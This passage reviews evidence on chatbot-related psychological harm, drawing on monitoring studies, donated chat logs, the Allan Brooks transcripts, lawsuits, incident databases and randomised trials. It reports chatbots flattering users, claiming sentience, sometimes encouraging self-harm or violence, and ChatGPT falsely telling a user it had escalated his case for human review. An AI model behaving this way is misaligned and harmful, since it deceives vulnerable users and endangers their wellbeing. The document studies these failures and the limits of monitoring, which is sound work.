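In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that monitoring should stop trying to detect psychological harm. They argue that such harm depends on the person and builds up over many exchanges, so a company can't see it in its logs. The company can see the model's replies, which it also controls, and scoring them reduces the need to examine what users write about their own lives.

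Akpinar and colleagues chose eight behaviours that are plausibly linked to harm and visible in a single reply. In four, the model claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the model's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to always agree, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

In the study's best detector, an inexpensive statistical model picked out suspicious replies, and a language model then confirmed or rejected each one. On replies labelled by hand, about 86% of its flags were correct and it caught about 76% of instances, averaged over the eight behaviours. But only one person did the labelling, and most of the replies came from test prompts written to provoke the behaviours.

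Results on real conversations depended heavily on the detector. In 10,066 replies from WildChat, a public collection of chats, the share with at least one flag ranged from 0.4% to 3.8% across four detectors. The language model alone flagged 0.4% and the two-stage detector 1.5%, which is odd because the two-stage detector is supposed to flag a reply only when the language model also flags it.

Replies can also be flagged as risky because of their style. In conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, the language model flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a physical body. About three quarters of the flagged replies contained stage directions between asterisks, so many were probably role-play.

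Akpinar and colleagues make a good case for using the method to monitor a model. A company could use it to see whether a new version claims to have feelings more often than the last one, or whether such claims cluster within a conversation. They did cluster in a collection of chats marked by delusional content, where the reply after a flagged one was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the same behaviour.

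But the method leaves out the user, so it would miss the differences in risk between users that Kempermann and colleagues found. Nobody has yet shown which patterns of flags predict that a user will get worse. Akpinar and colleagues say the most important next step is to link their measurements to users' outcomes.

### What outsiders can do with public chats

Companies keep most conversations private, but some collections are public. WildChat contains conversations from people who were given access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The version that Akpinar and colleagues used has 529,428 conversations, with toxic content and personal details filtered out. If severe reality distortion were as common in that version as in Claude's traffic, there would be about 400 cases, enough to study in some detail.

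These users are unusual. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's traffic with WildChat and with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. Coding was popular in all three, but WildChat had many requests for image-generator prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more people testing what the models could or would do. People who know that researchers will keep their chats may also be less likely to share private information. A rate from either collection is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, however many conversations it is based on.

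Outsiders whose records come from older models can still study a current model by sending it the users' old messages. This works best for the first message in a conversation, because later messages respond to what the old model wrote and may make little sense after a different reply.

Journalists have used chats that ChatGPT users made public through share links. In *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*, De Vynck and Merrill found questions about hair removal, a boyfriend's texts and survival rates after a paracetamol overdose. People choose which chats to share, so this sample is skewed as well. Using these chats also raises a problem of consent, because some users probably never meant to publish them. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) reports that more than 100,000 chats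 could still be found online after OpenAI tried to remove them.

### When a company measures itself

Anthropic and OpenAI led the studies that produced the rates for Claude and ChatGPT. A company that studies its own model chooses which harms to look for, what counts as "severe" and whether to publish the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives companies a reason to withhold usage data even when publishing it would serve the public.

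The choice of what to look for may matter most, because a harm that nobody searches for isn't counted. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigations team at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. It wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, and the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations there were.

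Companies also decide what to do with a finding. In the MIT Media Lab's copy of *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers recall that the joint study of emotional use gave them the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Three employees said that some colleagues found the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled for months. Those doubts may have been sincere, since a link between heavy use and dependence doesn't prove that breaks would help. But the company also had a conflict of interest, because breaks would have reduced use of its product.

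OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else. The team can ban accounts, and OpenAI may contact the police about an imminent threat. When the post was published, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. If so, the number of cases the team handles depends on its size as much as on the number of dangerous conversations.

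Complaints from users could provide a second source of data, but only if the company deals with them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful replies. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says it received one response, which did not address the content. Outside scrutiny can also reveal failures in a company's safeguards. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, released in October 2026, alongside a report that the alerts meant for parents had not worked.

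The companies' figures have some value despite the companies' self-interest. Anthropic published two unflattering findings, that users prefer some of the riskier conversations and that these conversations appear to have become more common over time. Sharma and colleagues also released their grading instructions, and Phang and colleagues their classifiers, so anyone with a set of chats can apply the same criteria. But outsiders can't repeat either study on the original conversations. A system like Clio could partly solve this with little extra work. Independent researchers could write the questions and check the grading on invented chats, and the company could run the analysis on its own records and share only the totals.

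## What case reports, lawsuits and incident databases show

Unlike company records, case reports, lawsuits and incident databases start from people who came to harm, or say they did.

### Chats donated by people who say they were harmed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some volunteered through an online survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Their chats contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. About 81% of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

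The researchers read through the logs, noted recurring behaviour, and narrowed 53 draft categories to 28 codes. For example, one code marks messages in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and another marks those in which the chatbot claims to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for those about self-harm and violence.

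To check the model, three researchers labelled each of 560 messages without seeing the model's labels. The model matched the majority label 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57. Agreement among the researchers was only slightly higher, at 0.61 on a similar measure. The model's agreement with the researchers was far lower for some codes, with a kappa of 0.08 for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 flagged for violence. This review removed false alarms but could not find messages the model had missed.

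The chatbots were sycophantic, flattering or affirming the user, in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% they attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or be sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a romantic message from either side, the conversation typically went on for more than twice as long as after other messages.

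Replies to people in crisis were inconsistent. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and it encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. It did worse with violent thoughts, encouraging them in 33.3% of cases and discouraging violence in only 16.7%, according to the online summary by Moore and colleagues. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

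The study by Moore and colleagues has no comparison group. They left out logs without signs of delusion and had no chats from people who used chatbots just as heavily without harm, so they can't say whether sycophancy is more common in harmful conversations than in ordinary ones. One of the most common behaviours they counted as sycophantic was restating what the user had just said, which many harmless replies also do.

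A case-control study would help by comparing people who suffered an outcome with similar people who did not. Suppose researchers collected logs from 19 equally heavy users who were unharmed. If the chatbot had claimed sentience in 18 of those logs too, such claims would not help predict who gets hurt. If it had done so in only 6, the odds of finding a claim would be 39 times as high among the harmed users (18/1 divided by 6/13). That would be a strong lead but not proof of cause, because someone who is already losing touch with reality may press a chatbot to say it is conscious. The link between romance and long conversations may not be causal either, since people attached to a chatbot may both declare their love and keep talking.

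Donated chats also lack diagnoses, which clinical records can supply. Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large sample of psychiatrists' notes, in which Olsen and others identified 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot might have played a harmful role. Such notes can establish little more than that possibility.

### The Allan Brooks transcripts

A single case can be informative if somebody reads all of it. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT lasted 300 hours. Brooks gave up the belief after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

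Brooks let Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, study the transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks tried to report the problem. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI, and a few hours later it wrote that the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about "a severe psychological impact". The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the next was a generic message about the model's mistakes.

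Adler also ran some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published for studying emotional use. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, more than 85% of a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process. OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

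One transcript can disprove a general claim, such as the claim that a company's staff will catch the worst cases. Unlike a count of messages, it also shows the order of events. It can't show what Brooks would have believed that month without ChatGPT, but he had no psychiatric history, so ChatGPT is a more plausible cause than it would be for someone who was already delusional. The 85% figure also needs a baseline from ordinary chats, where the same classifier might flag many replies too.

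Such cases also don't show how many people have been harmed. In October 2025 Nolan cited an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusions after long chatbot conversations. OpenAI estimated that month that 0.07% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The count of 17 depends on who went public, and OpenAI's figure includes people who would have been ill anyway.

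### What lawsuits add

Lawsuits make private conversations public, along with their dates. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a complaint about a 15-year-old boy who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. The suit alleges that the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. According to the complaint, he sent his first suicidal messages in late March 2026 and had his last exchanges with the chatbot on 22 April. If those dates are right, OpenAI's safeguards had about four weeks to work. The weekly percentages a company reports don't show this kind of individual timeline. Litigation can also force a company to hand over internal documents that it would not otherwise publish.

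But a legal complaint gives only one side's account, and its purpose is to win the case. Lawyers choose which clients to represent and which passages to quote. Chat logs may well establish what the chatbot wrote, but the claim that it caused the harm remains an inference. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, for example, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. A transcript could prove that the daughter confided in ChatGPT that night, but it could not prove that she would otherwise have lived.

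EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) covers a suit over the death of a woman with epilepsy. According to the complaint, she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. Here too, the article notes that no court has tested whether this contributed to her death.

The main cases are at an early stage. By 1 December 2026, 33 suits against OpenAI were proceeding together before one judge in San Francisco, most of them alleging product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to the San Francisco Focal, a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. A ruling would settle which standard applies, but not whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT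 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate case, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

State governments have also sued, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Such cases may depend more on what OpenAI told parents than on what caused a particular injury. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

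Many lawsuits may end in settlements, which leave the question of cause open. The chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over teenagers' mental health and suicides, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite. Even a verdict would decide only one case, and in American civil trials the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not.

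### Counting incidents

Two public databases try to collect such events systematically. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports of the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and sort news articles that seem to describe incidents or hazards. Both therefore depend on journalists. Mengesha and colleagues note that such databases overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent harms that are slow or spread thinly over many people.

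Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to find matching entries, then inspected the matches themselves. Some were composite stories, which report a general warning or a statistic instead of a single event.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: all matches | 2 | 12 |
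| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor: all matches | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

The 12 matches for 2025 in the AI Incident Database consist of six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite stories. The OECD monitor's 77 matches include only three distinct individual cases, because many are composite stories and the same event is often listed more than once. From 2024 to 2025, raw matches rose sixfold in the AI Incident Database and nearly tenfold in the OECD monitor, while individual cases tripled in both. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the relevant conversations also tripled. With so few cases, though, one more or one fewer in 2024 would greatly change the trend.

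In the same search, the language model also estimated how many instances of harm each entry covered, since one entry can describe harm to many people. The estimates for 2025 added up to between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two for 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite stories, and neither was based on a count of injuries. One concerned an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The other was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. That figure is a poor measure of harm caused by ChatGPT because it counts people who were at risk regardless of what ChatGPT wrote back to them.

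Mengesha and colleagues use the databases only to set a minimum and base their main estimates on other sources. Even for a minimum, overlap between the different kinds of case evidence is a problem. Some of the 19 people in the Stanford study had already told their stories to the press, and many of the OECD monitor's matches are reports of lawsuits. One death can appear as a news story, a complaint and several database entries, so agreement between these sources is weaker confirmation than it seems.

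The purpose of a database also affects what it contains. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources and kept 68 for which the public record included all or much of the conversation. They included only failures that could harm the deployer, the organisation that offered the chatbot to the public, and classified each by its most serious consequence for that organisation. The main harm was damage to reputation in 87% of cases and financial loss in only two cases.

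The method almost guarantees that result. The collection counts harm to a user only through the trouble it causes the deployer. For example, it treats the withdrawal of Tessa, an eating-disorder charity's chatbot that had given dieting advice, as severe reputational damage. The collection also includes only failures that became public, and publicity is what damages a reputation. It would miss a case in which a company quietly refunded a customer. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge the bias and warn against treating the collection as a quantitative benchmark.

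Collections like this are more useful as test material, because a real failure makes a good test however often it happens. Le Jeune and colleagues ran the 68 conversations through ten moderation systems, along with versions in which they had corrected the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 8 of the 68 and none of the corrected versions. GPT-4o, given a description of each type of failure, flagged 61 of the 68 but also wrongly flagged about 8% of the corrected versions.

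### Legal duties to report

Evidence that starts from known cases can establish that a harm occurs and how it unfolds, but not how often. Compulsory reporting could make the count of cases more complete, as it has in aviation and medicine. The existing duties are narrow, however. Mengesha and colleagues describe the law as of May 2026:

- **European Union:** The AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine these reports or publish them, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.
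- **California:** The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to a handful of leading developers. It covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and does not require public disclosure.
- **New York:** The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act will impose similarly narrow duties from 2027.

A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would fall outside the two American laws unless it was part of a much larger incident. The European rules might cover more cases, but researchers could learn little from reports they can't see. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of adverse events with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Those borderline cases could provide some of the comparison that their own study lacked. Even with complete reports,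 researchers would need a measure of total chatbot use to calculate how often harm occurs.

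## What experiments and surveys with people show

Case reports don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A randomised trial can estimate this for a group. Let Y₁ be someone's loneliness after a month with a chatbot, and Y₀ the same person's loneliness after a month without one. The effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, but nobody can observe both. If researchers choose at random who gets the chatbot, the groups with and without it will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, such as a recent bereavement. The difference between the groups' average scores then estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀.

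The protection from random assignment covers only what the researchers randomized. It doesn't cover how long participants choose to chat, who drops out, or alternatives the researchers didn't offer.

### Loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial alongside their analysis of ChatGPT's logs. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (any topic, set personal topics and set impersonal topics).

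The differences between the groups were small. Average loneliness at the start was 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4. The regression coefficients for loneliness were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive voice, both compared with text, and +0.03 for assigned personal topics compared with free choice of topic.

Even these estimates are open to doubt, because the analysis adjusts for minutes of daily use, which the assignment had changed. People assigned the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and those assigned text averaged 4.35. Someone who types for six minutes is therefore a keener user than someone who speaks for six minutes, so comparing the two brings back some of the bias that randomisation had removed.

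Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but every group used a chatbot, so the fall could reflect the season or anything else that happened that month.

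In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They blocked participants' access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect that would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. In-person contact rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant change in mood, general well-being or working time.

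Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had been taking small requests for help to the chatbot instead of to a colleague or a friend. Only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers described this, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 standard deviations. However, 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey and only 66% of the comparison group did, and people who had enjoyed the break may have been more willing to report on it. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

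The results of the two trials are somewhat hard to reconcile. If heavy use caused the loneliness that Fang and colleagues observed, heavy users should benefit most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this, although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more.

A third trial varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The versions that sought a relationship raised sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points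 on a 100-point scale. They were 11 points more engaging than the cold versions at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Compared with a separate sample who talked to the AI only once, the daily users had no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

### Flattery and advice

The appeal of the warm versions faded, which suggests caution about single-session experiments, including the best-known work on flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether flattering replies make people less willing to repair a conflict. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a language model over eight rounds of live chat. One version of the model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial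 models do, and the other was much less agreeable.

On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a drop of about 10%. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma and read a single reply. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply made a significant difference. Participants rated the flattering replies as better and were more inclined to use the model again.

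Participants stated these intentions soon after the exchange, and nobody checked who apologised. It is also unclear whether it was bad that people in the live experiment were less willing to apologise. The imagined dilemmas came from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, but no outsider had judged the 800 real quarrels, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

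People report acting on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants said they had followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites evidence that people are less likely to adopt a chatbot's moral advice when the chatbot justifies it badly.

People can have trouble picking out the correct suggestions from a chatbot. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7% correct. The control group, who used their usual sources, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

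Most people who consulted a model also chose the wrong level of care, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The control group did much the same, so this result doesn't show that the chatbots made people's choices worse.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Some harms depend on what a model enables people to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with laboratory work that resembles making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers set goals but provided no protocols, and the assessors did not know which group each participant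 was in.

Four of the people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with any effect from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial this small had a good chance of detecting an effect only if models roughly tripled the rate.

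The models looked more helpful on measures of partial progress. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably gave modest help. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

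The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is more confident that models help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that novices in AISI's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The correlation between use and success may not be causal, since determined participants may both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between heavier use and success in cell culture.

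Laboratory skill is a risk factor by the definition used here. For harm to follow, somebody would also have to want to misuse it.

### Compared with what?

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that researchers can't call a chatbot harmful until they say what they are comparing it with. His first example is research on flattery. In one experiment, researchers told the less agreeable model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The headline finding that models endorse users' actions 49% more often than humans do comes from comparing them with Reddit users and advice columnists. But most people probably take a quarrel to a spouse or a friend, who may side with them even more readily than a chatbot does.

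The criticism is fair if the question is whether people handle their quarrels worse because chatbots exist, which the study by Cheng and colleagues doesn't show. It applies less to a developer choosing between two versions of a model, who needs to know the effect of more flattery compared with less, which the study did measure.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. The AI groups had twelve conversations over three weeks. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that, by the end, people with the flattering version were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. But the group without AI had no task between the first and last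 surveys, so any difference between it and the AI groups could partly come from the AI groups spending twelve sessions thinking about their problems.

In medicine, a chatbot's measured benefit depends heavily on what it is compared with. In a 2025 trial, adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders spent four weeks using Therabot, a chatbot that experts trained for mental health treatment. They improved significantly more than a control group on a waiting list for Therabot. Tappin notes that being on a waiting list may make symptoms worse, because people know they could be getting treatment and are not. The trial had no group with a human therapist, yet the university's press release and some news coverage suggested that Therabot rivalled human-led therapy.

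A waiting list can still be a realistic comparison. Peart and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.7 million people in England were waiting for mental health care in 2025. In a poll for the charity Mental Health UK, 24% of people who used chatbots for their mental health gave long waits as a reason. Therabot's result may be a reasonable guide for them, but it is much less useful for somebody who would otherwise see a therapist next week.

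Studies of loneliness compare chatbots with a wider range of alternatives. Tappin describes several experiments from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games.

| Alternative to the chatbot | Length | Loneliness with the chatbot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting to an anonymous stranger online | 15 minutes | About the same | Tappin |
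| Watching YouTube, or sitting with one's thoughts | 15 minutes | Lower | Tappin |
| An ordinary day without the chat | One week | Lower on most days | *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* |
| Playing word games | Three weeks | No significant difference | *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* |
| Going without AI assistants | Two weeks | Higher | Zhao and colleagues |

Besides using different comparisons, the studies in the table differ in when they measured loneliness and whom they analysed. The experiments that favour the chatbot measured loneliness immediately after a conversation, when any company might help, and the week-long study analysed only people who completed all seven days. The two longer trials measured something closer to a lasting state. None of the five studies compared a chatbot with an evening with friends.

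The pattern is similar for factual questions. Tappin cites experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety in which people who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, and did about as well as people who searched the web. Results were mixed when ChatGPT was compared with material written by experts, and it sometimes did worse. Most of this work used older versions of ChatGPT.

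The choice of baseline can also have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to cause people to make significantly harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. Companies that break the rule could face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. Tappin found no explanation of what "otherwise" means in the Act or its guidelines.

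The right baseline may also shift as more people use chatbots. Tappin points out that the friend someone would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot. A trial can't measure that change if it takes AI away from one person while everyone around them keeps it.

### When a companion changes overnight

Companies have changed AI companions' personalities in ways that researchers could hardly impose on people deliberately. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied two such updates as natural experiments, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances at a known moment. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, and many users found it colder than the model it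 replaced. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people posted petitions and testimonials within hours.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after an update to each product. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

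The users' distress did not cause the updates, so the timing largely rules out reverse causation. But the study counts posts, so it can't show how many people were distressed. Suppose a forum had 130 negative posts and 870 others in the month before an update. If the next month had about 530 negative posts and the same number of others, the negative share would rise from 13% to 38%, and a small number of very active users could have written most of the negative posts. People who post on these forums are also likely to be heavy users, and De Freitas expects the average user to react less strongly.

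The larger jump for Replika fits its focus on intimate relationships. It may also reflect how each company made its change, since Replika users lost a feature without warning, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance.

The study measures the harm of taking a companion away, but it can't show whether the same people would have been better off never having had one. An earlier paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. That closeness may have helped them until the update, but it also meant the company could hurt them by changing the app.

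### Surveys and health records

Surveys can estimate how many people are exposed. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues asked the 2,028 British participants about their use of AI over the past year. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these people used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and few used dedicated companion apps. The sample matched the census, but everyone in it had agreed to spend a month talking to an AI, so the true share among British adults may well be lower.

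In the Mental Health UK poll of 2,000 adults, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or well-being. Boles cites a US poll in which 27% used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. These figures may differ more because the questions were worded differently than because the polls covered different countries.

Researchers can also ask users whether chatbots helped or hurt them. In the Mental Health UK poll, 66% of users found chatbots beneficial and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Subtracting 9% from 20% would not give a net benefit, because both figures depend on users' guesses about what would have happened without the chatbot.

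A survey that links chatbot use to distress can't show whether the chatbot use caused the distress, because lonely people may seek out chatbots, or something else, such as a divorce, may lead to both. Surveying the same people twice helps a little. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But someone whose marriage is failing might withdraw from friends, turn to a chatbot and then feel worse, even if the chatbot had no effect. Only 439 people answered the second survey, about a year later. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model of who returns, so the correction depends on that model's assumptions.

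The trial by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence that everyday AI use can increase loneliness, because the researchers chose at random who stopped using AI. It doesn't rule out the opposite effect, and both could occur at once.

Health records don't depend on a user's memory, but they mention a chatbot only if the patient brings it up and the clinician writes it down. They also miss people who never get care. Peart and colleagues cite figures showing that in England only 47.7% of people aged 16 to 74 with symptoms of a common mental health condition reported receiving medication or therapy. Even for patients in care, records can fail to show who was in danger. Among 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. Linked records could therefore give the date of a death or an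 admission, but they would often not show how ill the person was before using a chatbot.

### Who and what the trials miss

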